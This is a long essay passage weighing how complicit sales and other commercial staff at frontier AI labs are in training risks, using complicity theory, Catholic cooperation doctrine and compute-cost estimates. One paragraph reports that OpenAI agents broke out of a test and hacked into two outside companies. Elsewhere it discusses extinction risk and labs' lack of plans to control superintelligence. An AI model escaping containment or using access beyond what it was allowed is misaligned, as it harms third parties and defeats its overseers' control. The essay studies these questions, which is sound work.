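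Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E shares, which give employees votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity. A salesperson who makes such a pledge gives up some of her financial gain and gets a small say in how the company is run.

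Gaining from a wrong seems to be separate from being complicit in it. If a thief leaves stolen money to his niece and she finds out where it came from, she ought to give it back, but she had no part in the theft. Someone who helps the thief for nothing is still complicit. Lepora and Goodin's formula has no term for gain. A salesperson who gave away all her commission would still have contributed just as much to training.

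Pay can still affect blame indirectly. High pay makes it harder for an employee to claim she had no choice, at least once she has savings to live on. It also gives her a motive to believe the company's reassurances, so she should be more suspicious of her confidence in them. And if the training is wrong, she may owe something to the people it endangers, perhaps by giving away part of her earnings, whether or not she is to blame for taking the job.

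Sales staff and capabilities researchers both hold equity, so equity alone can't make one group more complicit than the other. Sales staff, unlike researchers, also earn commission, but they earn it for selling finished models, while researchers' salaries pay for the training work itself.

### People who stayed and people who left

The insiders who have spoken publicly about the danger are mostly researchers. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Financial Express. He thought people inside them understood the possible consequences but faced strong competitive pressure. Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10%, has stayed at Anthropic. He says the company is trying to solve the problem but doesn't yet have a plan for controlling AI far more intelligent than people.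 Both men know much more about the training than sales staff do, and neither was describing work in a sales team.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, came closer to the commercial side. In two years as a researcher at OpenAI, she helped shape how the company built and priced its models and worked on early safety policies. She resigned in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She also thought that depending on advertising would give OpenAI a strong incentive to break its own rules, and compared the company to Facebook.

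Hitzig objected to what advertising might do to OpenAI's users. She didn't argue that the company's revenue was tainted because it paid for frontier training. She said that advertising isn't unethical in itself, and that AI is expensive to run and has to be funded somehow. Her resignation therefore gives little support to the case against people who sell ordinary subscriptions.

Hardly any sellers, growth leads or marketers have publicly explained why they stayed at a frontier AI company despite these risks, or left because of them. Some may never have connected their work to the risks. Others may think about it often but keep quiet because they have signed confidentiality agreements or because their next employer might be a customer. Journalists also have more reason to ask researchers about the risk of human extinction than to ask sales staff. Without such accounts, nobody can say how many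 sellers are like Agnes and how many like Omar.

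## Distance from harm: commercial staff compared with capabilities staff

Suppose a seller and a pretraining engineer at Anthropic know the same things about the danger, want the same things and are equally free to leave. If the training is wrong, the engineer is probably more to blame, because she does more to advance it and has more control over it. This compares only typical cases, though, and someone who runs one of Anthropic's biggest accounts may contribute more to the next model than an engineer who shares a small improvement with twenty colleagues.

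### What makes a contribution larger

In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the badness of the wrong is the same for everyone at the company. Responsibility and shared purpose vary from person to person, but probably not much between departments. So any general difference between commercial and capabilities staff has to come mostly from how much they contribute. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", so its scores are only approximate.

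*On complicity and compromise* defines several parts of contribution, including centrality. Centrality is the share of the possible ways of committing the wrong, weighted by likelihood, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Anthropic will pay for its next model from cash it already has, a 30% chance that it will need investors who are impressed by its sales, and a 10% chance that it will need customers' money directly. The sales force as a whole would then have a centrality of 40%, compared with 100% for the pretraining team, which is necessary however the model is funded.

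A single member of either group is almost never necessary, since her colleagues would carry on without her. Lepora and Goodin don't accept that as a complete excuse. If four marksmen hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, none of them made a difference, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed. But if the wrong is simply training the next model, one seller and one engineer both have a centrality close to zero. The two differ clearly only if the wrong can be larger or smaller, as it can when a bigger or earlier model imposes more risk.

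Proximity depends on how many chance events and other people's choices lie between the act and the wrong. After a seller closes a deal, the customer has to pay, executives have to order more compute because of it, a supplier has to deliver the chips, and someone has to assign them to training. After an engineer finds a better optimizer, her managers have to adopt it and start the run. Everything that has to happen between the training run and any harm is the same for both, so it can't make one more distant than the other.

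An act is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, and Lepora and Goodin think such an act can matter a great deal even if it comes early in the chain. Timing is whether the help comes before, during or after the wrong. Help that comes afterwards can still count if it keeps a wrongful practice going. The seller is roughly in this position, since she sells the result of the last training run and helps to pay for the next.

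Planning role is whether a person makes the plan or follows it. Lepora and Goodin imagine one scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job on it purely for pay, to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. Lepora and Goodin also consider whether a person adopts the plan and adjusts her work to help it succeed, or just does what she has to.

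A pretraining engineer might not fit the formula, because it covers only people who contribute to somebody else's wrong. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the getaway driver in a bank robbery is a co-principal, who commits the robbery together with the others. So are consultants who customise and install a database that an oppressive government will use to track innocent people. An engineer who launches and monitors a training run looks a lot like those consultants. But if she works to a specification and doesn't care whether the run goes ahead, she is more like the scientist who works purely for pay. If she is a co-principal, she differs from the seller in kind as well as degree, and Lepora and Goodin consider doing a wrong worse than contributing to it, other things being equal.

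### Six jobs compared

The ratings below are rough judgements that apply these definitions to typical people in each job. Lepora and Goodin did not make them. The table has no column for timing because all six people do their work before or during the next training run.

| Job | Centrality | Proximity | Hard to reverse | Planning role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | High | High | High | Medium | Improves the next model directly. Colleagues keep the knowledge if she leaves. She proposes experiments but doesn't decide whether to train. |
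| Post-training engineer | Medium to high | High | Medium | Medium | Makes a trained model more capable or useful. The company can withdraw a bad update but keeps the methods. |
| Product manager | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Brings in revenue through features, and sometimes tells researchers what the model can't do. |
| Enterprise seller | Low to medium | Low | Medium | Low | Brings in large sums, but others decide how to spend them. Customers build Claude into their work, though many can cut their spending. |
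| Growth lead | Low | Low | Low | Low | Brings in many small customers, some of whom would have come anyway. Most can cancel within a month. |
| Office administrator | Very low | Low | Low | None | Keeps the building running, and would do much the same job at any company. |

The seller's centrality rating is among the most doubtful. "Low" seems right as long as Anthropic has plenty of cash and can't get enough chips. If its compute bills outgrow its cash in 2028, sales revenue could determine how much it trains, and the seller might move above the product manager. The growth lead would move up for the same reason. She might pass the seller if she works on a free consumer app whose conversations turn out to be valuable training data, because companies don't train on business customers' data by default.

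The office administrator ranks lowest in complicity on almost any assumption, because the company could replace any one administrator within weeks and a better administrator hardly makes a better model. Administrators are necessary as a group, since no model would get trained if nobody ran the payroll or fixed the air conditioning.

The order also depends on which column matters most. There is a wide gap between the pretraining engineer and everyone else if reversibility matters most, but the six are fairly close together if planning role does, because the real planners are the executives.

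### Scaling, post-training and products

The gap between the two engineers in the table is based on an August 2024 ranking of technical work by 80,000 Hours, which put scaling up models ahead of building applications. 80,000 Hours grouped fine-tuning finished models with building applications because it expected the next generation of models to improve mainly through scale, data and algorithms.

That ranking may have started to go out of date by January 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Dario Amodei expects reinforcement learning to become central to scaling AI models. Companies usually do reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a post-training engineer who works on it could now be adding at least as much capability as a pretraining engineer, though one who adjusts the model's tone still adds very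 little.

Building applications may also contribute more than it did in 2024, at least when the application is a coding tool. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Staff also use it to run experiments and produce training data. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and thezvi considers this loop the core of the company's business plan. So a product manager who makes Claude Code better at large projects because banks want that may also speed up Anthropic's own researchers. She would then rank above the seller and perhaps close to the post-training engineer, even if she never speaks to a researcher.

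Some people who advise against capabilities work claim that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have so much freedom that nobody can take a product or operations job there without trying to advance the company's central mission. They think this is less true of Google, which has many other businesses. The claim is plausible for an engineer who notices a fault in the model while building a feature and sends the researchers a fix. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she has adopted the company's plan and is helping to make it work. The claim is much less plausible for an engineer who sets up invoicing in yen. She advances the mission mostly by helping the company get paid, as a salesperson does. Nobody seems to have counted how many product engineers do each kind of work.

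### A year of sales and a 1% saving

The table doesn't show how large the gap is between a seller and an engineer. One way to estimate it is to measure both contributions in dollars of compute. This needs several assumptions:

- The seller brings in $20 million a year that Anthropic would not otherwise have had. The company doesn't publish its sellers' results, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the year to September. If a third of employees were sellers and deserved all the credit, the average would be about $20 million each.
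- Every extra dollar of revenue adds $0.364 to compute for training, research and internal use, which was the average in the first half of 2026 on Tom's Hardware's figures.
- Anthropic spends $11.9 billion a year on this compute, or twice what it spent in the first half.
- The engineer finds, on her own, a way to do the same work with 1% less compute. It applies to the whole $11.9 billion for a year, and nobody else would have found it in that time.
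- Anthropic uses the compute it saves for more training and research.

On these assumptions, the seller's deals pay for about $7.3 million of compute and the engineer's discovery saves about $119 million. Matching that saving would take $326 million of sales, or more than 16 such sellers.

The seller's contribution is larger relative to the engineer's if the engineer had help, if a colleague would soon have made the same discovery, or if the seller runs a very large account.

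| What changes | Seller | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.3 million | $119 million |
| The discovery cuts only a third of the compute bill | $7.3 million | $40 million |
| A colleague would have found it a month later | $7.3 million | $9.9 million |
| Twenty people share the credit for it equally | $7.3 million | $5.9 million |
| The seller deserves half the credit for an average top-five account | about $300 million | $119 million |
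| Spending and revenue stay at the third-quarter rate for the rest of 2026 | $7.7 million | $190 million |
| Chips, not money, limit how much Anthropic trains | about zero | $119 million |

The first change is likely. Rai says the compute figure includes the use of Claude by Anthropic's sales and operations teams. A better optimizer for pretraining doesn't help a salesperson draft emails.

The month's delay is also realistic. Amodei estimated in January 2025, according to The Decoder, that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that pace, costs fall by 1% in under three days. A 1% saving is a small part of normal progress, and several people may be close to finding the same trick. But anyone who discounts the engineer's work for this reason should also discount the seller's. If the seller's replacement would have brought in $17 million, she adds only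 $3 million of revenue, or $1.1 million of compute, and the engineer again contributes more.

Sharing the credit is the easiest way to reverse the result. If 17 people contribute equally to the saving, the engineer's share is smaller than the seller's contribution. Training work is often a team effort, and many engineers will never find a 1% saving. Large deals also involve teams, including managers, lawyers and technical staff.

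A few sellers deal in much larger sums. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that about 250 customers each spent at least $10 million over a year. The five largest spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. A seller who deserves even a fifth of the credit for an account that size would match the engineer. Few could claim that much, because most customers pay by usage, and a customer's programmers may decide to use more Claude without speaking to anyone at Anthropic.

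The last two changes widen the gap, because the engineer's contribution grows with the company's compute bill, which has little effect on the seller's. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. If the same share went to training, research and internal use, a 1% saving is worth far more than $119 million, while a $20 million seller is worth about the same as before.

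When chips are scarce, a new customer can slow training down. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic ran training jobs in the evening on some of the Amazon chips it used, and paused them during the day, when customers were busier. A seller who brought in more daytime customers could not have added to training on those chips that week. An efficiency gain is most useful when chips are scarce, because it lets the company get more out of the chips it has.

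An ordinary engineer, then, probably contributes several times as much to the risk as an ordinary seller, although no published figures allow a precise ratio. Engineers can also make the excuse that one person hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors took part in NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would have added only 1/6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical conduct, a concern that applies equally to sellers.

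### A gang's accountant, driver and cook

Many people feel that sales staff are less to blame than capabilities staff simply because they are further from the danger, however much their work contributes to it. We can test that feeling by considering a gang of bank robbers whose members all know what the gang does.

The getaway driver never enters the bank, but hardly anyone would excuse him. He is otherwise close to the robbery, since he waits outside while it happens and the others depend on him to escape minutes later.

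The accountant works across town and has never seen a robbery. He hides the gang's money from the tax authorities and tells the gang how much it can spend on guns and cars before the next job. Weeks may pass between his work and the robbery it helps to pay for, and the others make many decisions in that time. He is much further from the robberies than the driver, yet he seems at least as much to blame, because his work supports every robbery and the gang couldn't easily replace him.

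The cook lives in the hideout and makes the robbers breakfast on the morning of the job. She is closer to the robbery than the accountant is in space, time and number of steps. Few people would blame her much for the robbery, since the robbers could have eaten at a café and she would cook the same breakfast for anyone.

So distance doesn't reliably mean less blame. It often goes with things that do reduce blame, such as little effect or little control. But the accountant, who is further from the harm than the cook, has a large effect, while the cook has almost none.

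An ordinary salesperson at an AI company isn't quite like any of the three, but is perhaps closest to someone who manages a lawful restaurant owned by the gang and knows that the gang spends part of the profits on guns. The restaurant serves good meals, which counts in the manager's favour. But if it pays for most of the guns, the manager isn't excused by working far from the bank.

Testing whether distance matters in itself requires holding everything else equal. Suppose one engineer saves Anthropic $7.3 million of compute and one seller brings in enough revenue to pay for $7.3 million more. Suppose also that they know and want the same things, and that their expected effects on training are equal after allowing for everything that could go wrong along the way. The seller can't claim less blame on the grounds that her deals might never lead to any training, since the expected effect already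 accounts for that. Lepora and Goodin give weight to proximity precisely because of this uncertainty, so reducing the seller's blame once for a 50% chance that her deal won't matter, and again because the deal is remote, counts the same uncertainty twice.

A salesperson can't distinguish herself from a capabilities engineer by saying that other people freely chose to spend the money on training, because other people also chose to use the engineer's discovery. The delay between her sales and any harm doesn't help her much either. Planting a bomb with a ten-year timer is no better than planting one with a ten-minute timer, unless the longer delay gives someone a real chance to find it.

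Control is a better reason. An engineer who sees a worrying test result can report it, refuse to run a particular experiment or suggest a safer design. A seller can't attach conditions to how the company spends her customers' money. An engineer who does nothing about a danger she could have reduced therefore bears extra blame. Using her position to make the training safer counts in her favour, and a seller rarely has a similar opportunity.

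Some philosophers would still say that committing a wrong yourself is worse than helping with it, even when effect and control are equal. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If he is right, the engineer is more to blame than the seller, provided that the engineer is a co-principal. But his argument only separates committing a wrong from helping with it, so it doesn't show that a seller five steps from the training is less to blame than a product manager three steps away, if their effects are the same.

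A person at a distance from a harm can be more to blame than the person who directly causes it. *On complicity and compromise* describes Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim shoots her, so he does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely and Jim doesn't. For a similar but much weaker reason, an engineer who would lose her visa if she resigned could be less to blame than a salesperson who is free to leave.

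### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theology has a much older way of dealing with distance. A person's cooperation is formal if she intends the wrong she helps with, and material if she doesn't. Formal cooperation is always wrong, however small the help. Material cooperation can be permissible if she has a good enough reason, and the reason must be weightier if the wrong is graver or her help is proximate (close to the wrong) rather than remote.

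Catholic teaching requires a strong justification for helping closely with a wrong. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no grave sin by carrying a ladder to help his master climb in and rape a woman, if he does so for fear of, say, dismissal. By contrast, the Vatican said in December 2020 that people who took Covid vaccines developed with cell lines from fetuses aborted decades earlier were cooperating only remotely in those abortions, and that taking the vaccines was morally acceptable when no alternative was available.

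The Catholic scheme and Lepora and Goodin's formula rank two equally reluctant employees in the same order. If a pretraining engineer wishes the company would stop, her cooperation is only material, but it is very close, so she needs a very serious reason to stay. If her work is part of the wrongful act itself, many Catholic moralists would say that no reason is enough. A reluctant seller's cooperation is more remote, so supporting a family might be reason enough for her to stay. That depends on how grave the wrong is, though, and an unjustified risk to everyone alive would be very grave.

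The two approaches disagree about people who want the training to happen. An office administrator might join because she hopes the company will train the most powerful model in the world. On the Catholic view, if that training is wrong, she intends the wrongdoing, so she cooperates formally and has no excuse for staying, however far her job is from the training. A reluctant engineer might have an excuse. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, blame comes in degrees, so the administrator's enthusiasm adds some, but she may still be less to blame than the engineer.

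The two approaches also differ on Dan, who wants a better model only so that he can sell it. Under the formula, he is less blameworthy than Ruth, the enthusiast. For a Catholic moralist, both cooperate formally, because wanting the training as a means is still intending it.

Whether an employee's cooperation is formal or material depends on how one describes the wrong. If the wrong is exposing people to danger, almost nobody at the company intends it, probably not even the chief executive, so nearly everyone's cooperation is material. If the wrong is training the model at all under present conditions, many employees intend it, so their cooperation is formal. Lepora and Goodin's measure of contribution doesn't change with the description in this way, which is an advantage when people disagree about what is wrong with the training.

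The two approaches also differ about a seller who has a good enough reason to stay. On the Catholic view, her material cooperation is permissible and she has done nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin would say she may have chosen the lesser evil but has still contributed to an evil, so she remains *pro tanto* blameworthy.

### A chief revenue officer and a junior seller

Rank can matter more than department. A junior seller follows a plan that other people made, with a list of possible customers, a price list and a quota. She has no say in how much compute the company orders, and if she left, her manager would give her customer list to someone else.

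A chief revenue officer, the executive in charge of sales, helps make that plan. She sets sales targets, decides how many people to hire, and provides forecasts that the company uses to order compute years ahead. She may also attend discussions about whether to delay a launch. Executives in such jobs can expand a sales operation quickly. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) describes a managing director leading a global expansion, with more than 100 new positions planned in Dublin, London and Zurich.

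The compute calculation is also very different for her, because an executive who runs the whole sales operation can raise revenue by 1% much more easily than a junior engineer can cut the company's compute needs by 1%. Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026 was $32.6 billion a year, so if her decisions raised it by 1%, that would be $326 million. This would match the engineer's 1% saving, because the calculation assumes that compute rises in proportion to revenue.

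She also has fewer excuses. She can ask the head of safety what worries him and expect an answer, and she can probably afford to resign. If she helps decide how much to train and when, she is arguably a co-principal, even though she works in sales. In that case she is more to blame than most of the engineers, who carry out plans she helped approve.

The head of pretraining is probably more complicit than the chief revenue officer, since he has comparable influence over the company's plan and is much closer to the training. A junior engineer usually contributes more to the risk than a junior seller, but neither can do much about the company's direction. A junior seller who argues for caution might persuade her manager, whereas a chief revenue officer who tells her fellow executives to plan for slower growth may lead the company to order billions of dollars less compute.

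## Two defences: the training is not wrong, or the revenue does more good than harm

Commercial staff can accept that their revenue funds frontier training and still deny that they are complicit. They can reject premise 1 and argue that the training wrongs nobody, or reject premise 5 and argue that their revenue leaves people safer or better off than they would be without it.

### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

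Suppose a man points a gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, knowing it has a one in a thousand chance of firing. It doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he has wronged her. A pilot who flies over her house also exposes her to some chance of death, but hardly anyone thinks he wrongs her. A rule against imposing any risk on others would ban flying, driving and gas cookers, so a theory of wrongful risk has to explain the difference between the two cases.

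The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to have other people put them at risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is still acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them gains from living in a society where people may drive. The gunman's victim gains nothing from his game, so on Hansson's view she could complain even if he enjoyed it enormously.

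In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk takes away safe options, even from people it never harms. If someone hides a trap on one of the paths through a wood, a walker who chooses another path is unhurt, but she had fewer safe paths than she thought. Oberdiek counts this as a loss of autonomy even if she never hears about the trap. His account fits the sleeper less naturally, since the sleeper wasn't choosing anything, but it fits a risk of human extinction rather well, because such a risk leaves nobody a safe option.

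Oberdiek judges whether a risk is permissible by asking whether the person imposing it could justify it to each individual who bears it. This can give a different answer from adding up expected deaths. Suppose a training run has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. For each person, that is roughly the risk of a few hours' driving, and a decent chance of better medicine might justify it. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected toll is around 8,200 deaths, and a government would hardly license a factory expected to kill that many. If the chance were one in a hundred, the two methods would agree, because almost nobody would accept that risk for herself either.

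### Frontier training as defenders and critics describe it

Defenders can argue that the company is like the pilot. They can describe the next model as a somewhat better version of a product people already use safely. They can add that the company tests it before release, that governments know about the training and allow it, and that nearly everyone may eventually benefit from the medicines and cheaper services AI makes possible.

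Joe Carlsmith describes the same industry very differently. He spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI, before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the best available plan is to get lucky or have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time.

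Some politicians agree with the critics. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws warned of a catastrophe from the companies' "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment and safety".

Hardly anyone has consented to the training in any ordinary sense. Voters in the United States could elect people who would restrict it, which is a weak form of consent, but a farmer in Malawi can't. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody asked the farmer about electricity or air travel either. Hansson's test then depends on whether she gains. She may gain more than most shareholders if AI helps to produce an effective malaria vaccine, but if the benefits never reach her, she bears the same risk of extinction as the shareholders and gets nothing in return.

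A risk that someone could easily avoid is also harder to justify than an equal one that nobody can. The obvious precaution here is to wait, but people may die in the meantime whom AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of about 0.7 points would be enough.

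Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of safety research would cut it to 9%, should therefore want to wait. But if they think the risk is 0.05%, they should not, because even removing it entirely would save fewer lives than the 6 million lost to the delay. Carlsmith similarly thinks, without doing this arithmetic, that even selfish people would probably do better if superintelligence came a few years later and was safer.

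Delaying training might not make it safer, though. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible hardware overhang, in which the world's supply of chips keeps growing while training slows. When training speeds up again, models could improve in one large jump, leaving little time to study versions that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous.

People also disagree about when the danger begins. Carlsmith's verdict concerns superintelligence, but a salesperson in 2026 is helping to pay for the next Claude, which may not be superintelligent. If the serious risk is several models away, the next training run may not wrong anyone by itself. Critics then have to show that this run makes a later, dangerous one more likely and that the company won't stop in time.

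Even someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can't completely dismiss premise 1. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither company had agreed to that risk, and better containment would have reduced it. This wrong was ordinary in scale, so any complicity a salesperson had in it would be slight.

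Even people who accept the critics' account of the danger may hesitate to blame one company, because its rivals would carry on if it stopped. Carlsmith thinks this is the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, since he doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. This defence differs from the pilot's, because a company that relies on it admits that nobody should be imposing this risk, and argues that the world is better off with the company in the race.

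### Revenue as a means to safety

Anthropic has made that argument since its early years. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that some of the most important safety research may require very capable models, which are expensive. Customers' money also keeps a company in the position of having a leading model, where governments listen to it and it can show rivals that a precaution is practical.

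80,000 Hours gives an example of such influence. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules about which safeguards more dangerous models would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, apparently because of it. 80,000 Hours adds that if a company really does manage to stay at the frontier while lowering the overall risk, helping it would be very valuable, even in a job unrelated to safety. Salespeople can defend their work on this ground only if their company meets that condition.

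In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety got about 6% of AI research compute. If the other 94% all went on work that raised the risk, the safety work she relies on would have to lower it nearly 16 times as much per dollar of compute as the rest raised it, just to offset the increase. That is conceivable, because other companies can copy a good safety method and influencing laws takes hardly any compute. But companies can also copy each other's ideas for better models, and nobody has measured either effect.

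OpenAI made a different argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). If companies release gradually improving models, schools, banks and governments can adjust to each one before the next arrives, instead of being surprised by a technology kept in a laboratory until it is very powerful. This argument suits commercial staff particularly well, because their job is to get the public to use the current model.

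But their revenue also brings the next model closer. If a bank needs a year to adapt its fraud checks and new models arrive every four months, selling to more customers won't help the bank catch up. 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures is in tension with OpenAI's argument, since a sudden increase in compute could make progress less gradual. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that companies might need to pace development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", Axios reports. Gradual release also can't protect outsiders from a model that escapes while the company is still testing it.

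The products also do good directly. A firm that pays $1 million for Claude presumably expects to gain more than $1 million from it, and a patient whose doctor spends less time on paperwork gains too. These benefits count, but most come from a model that already exists, so they justify selling it more clearly than training its successor. The seller can't easily separate the two, because her customers mostly want the newest models. She should also count only the benefits her customers wouldn't have got from a rival, just as she would want critics to count only the training that her sales add.

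### Every company can say the same

OpenAI's founders worried about leaving advanced AI to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they disagreed with it about safety. Each new company gave its founders a way to make AI more carefully, but also added a competitor. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong, though the sales teams at all five may be equally sincere.

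That doesn't make the claim false for all of them. When 80,000 Hours revised its advice in August 2024, the monitoring project AI Lab Watch rated Anthropic best at avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. But a company can be more careful than its rivals and still raise the risk by competing with them. 80,000 Hours also expects the commercial pressure they share to make the companies behave more alike.

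Anthropic's pledge to pause tests this. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

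A defender can argue that pausing alone would only have let a less careful developer take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a similar point in an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's essay. Speaking for himself, he said he would stop if there were clear signs that a powerful model had harmful goals. If the evidence were ambiguous, he would ask whether stopping might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on.

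This is a reasonable way to think about a single decision, but it makes the promise much less useful to anyone relying on it. A commitment that lapses when a rival is close gives the least protection when competition is most intense. Before February, a seller could say that she was strengthening a company that had committed to stop. Now she has to trust its leaders to judge well at the time, while they face compute bills that they must pay whether or not they stop.

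Her one new argument is that her work might make a pause possible, if Anthropic will pause only when it is well ahead and good sales help it get ahead. But rivals can respond by training more, and a company with a lead may use it to go faster.

Anthropic's more recent position is similar. On Thezvi's reading of its October prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. It has gone slightly further than this, delaying a training run by at least six weeks and holding back an earlier model for some months. These decisions show that Anthropic will make some sacrifices, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier, which the case for revenue may eventually require.

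If every company would stop provided the others did, each might have a duty to act as it wants all of them to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors have made clear they would continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a common policy. That is a good reason for one company not to stop alone for ever, but it doesn't support lobbying against rules that would make everyone slow down.

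### Why Carlsmith's reasons don't carry over to sales

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about the present AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He warns that such comparisons can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on it doing the right thing at great commercial cost. He thinks everyone who chooses to work there should face the fact that the company might play a part in human extinction.

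His decision doesn't depend on the company being good overall. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers probably harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there because of what they do. He hoped that work on Claude's character would be similar. He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

A seller can't use this argument, because she has no separate safety work to set against the harm. Carlsmith observes that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, and a seller's job involves little besides that. His safety work could make it right for him to join a harmful company, but she can be right to sell for Anthropic only if its growth does more good than harm, or if she has another good reason to work there, such as earning money to give away.

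It isn't enough for her to think that the growth is probably good. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that the growth lowers the risk and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by twice as much. Her sales then do harm on average.

### Complicity that is right on balance

Lepora and Goodin think a person can be complicit and still do the right thing. Goodin (2013) explains in *Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's "On Complicity & Compromise"* that they wanted a theory for people who knowingly help others do wrong because it is the only way to do some good. Lepora had faced this problem herself as a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières. Goodin thinks such people have contributed to something bad, but that the good they do can justify it.

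The main example in *On complicity and compromise* is the refugee camps that formed outside Rwanda in 1994. Soldiers who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps, recruited in them and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies knew that the soldiers would take some of the food and supplies. The UN refugee agency had camp leaders draw up the lists of who should receive food, which made it easy to steal. But cholera was killing tens of thousands of refugees in the camp at Goma, and an agency that withdrew would have abandoned them.

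Lepora and Goodin say that helping may have been right if there was no other way to get urgent aid to the refugees and doing so mattered more than not contributing to the abuse. They think medical help at the height of the epidemic met that standard, but that agencies should refuse to take part when the harm they contribute to would outweigh the good. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps in November 1994, after the epidemic had passed, while other sections stayed longer.

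The judgement depends on what else the agencies could have done. If a clinic across the border could have treated the same patients without feeding the soldiers, working in the camps would have been much harder to defend.

A seller's defence is weaker than the aid workers' in some ways. The aid workers treated patients themselves and could see whether they recovered, but the seller relies on her company to do good later with money she can't direct. The refugees who were treated were also among the people the soldiers endangered, while the seller's customers get the product and everyone else bears the risk. But she may be contributing to something much less bad. The soldiers had committed genocide, whereas the leaders of AI companies mostly hope to do good and may succeed.

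Even a seller with a good enough reason to stay should keep her contribution as small as she can while still doing that good, just as an aid agency should guard its stores. Her justification can also expire. Goodin describes how one small compromise leads to another, until a person is contributing far more than she meant to and still telling herself that it is the only way.

### What a seller would have to check

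An employee who relies on the good that revenue does is relying on several claims, and evidence could defeat any of them.

| What she relies on | What she can look at | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More revenue means more safety work | Safety's share of compute and staff as sales grow | The share falls, or safety teams are short of ideas and not money |
| Her company is more careful than its rivals | Outside ratings, and what it has given up for safety | Rivals take the same precautions, or it makes only cheap sacrifices |
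| It will stop when it should | Its written commitments, and who can enforce them | It weakens them when a rival catches up, or overrules its evaluators to meet a launch date |
| It improves laws and industry standards | Its record of lobbying | It works in private against rules it supports in public |
| She couldn't do as much good with less harm | Other jobs, and what she could donate from them | A job elsewhere would let her do nearly as much |

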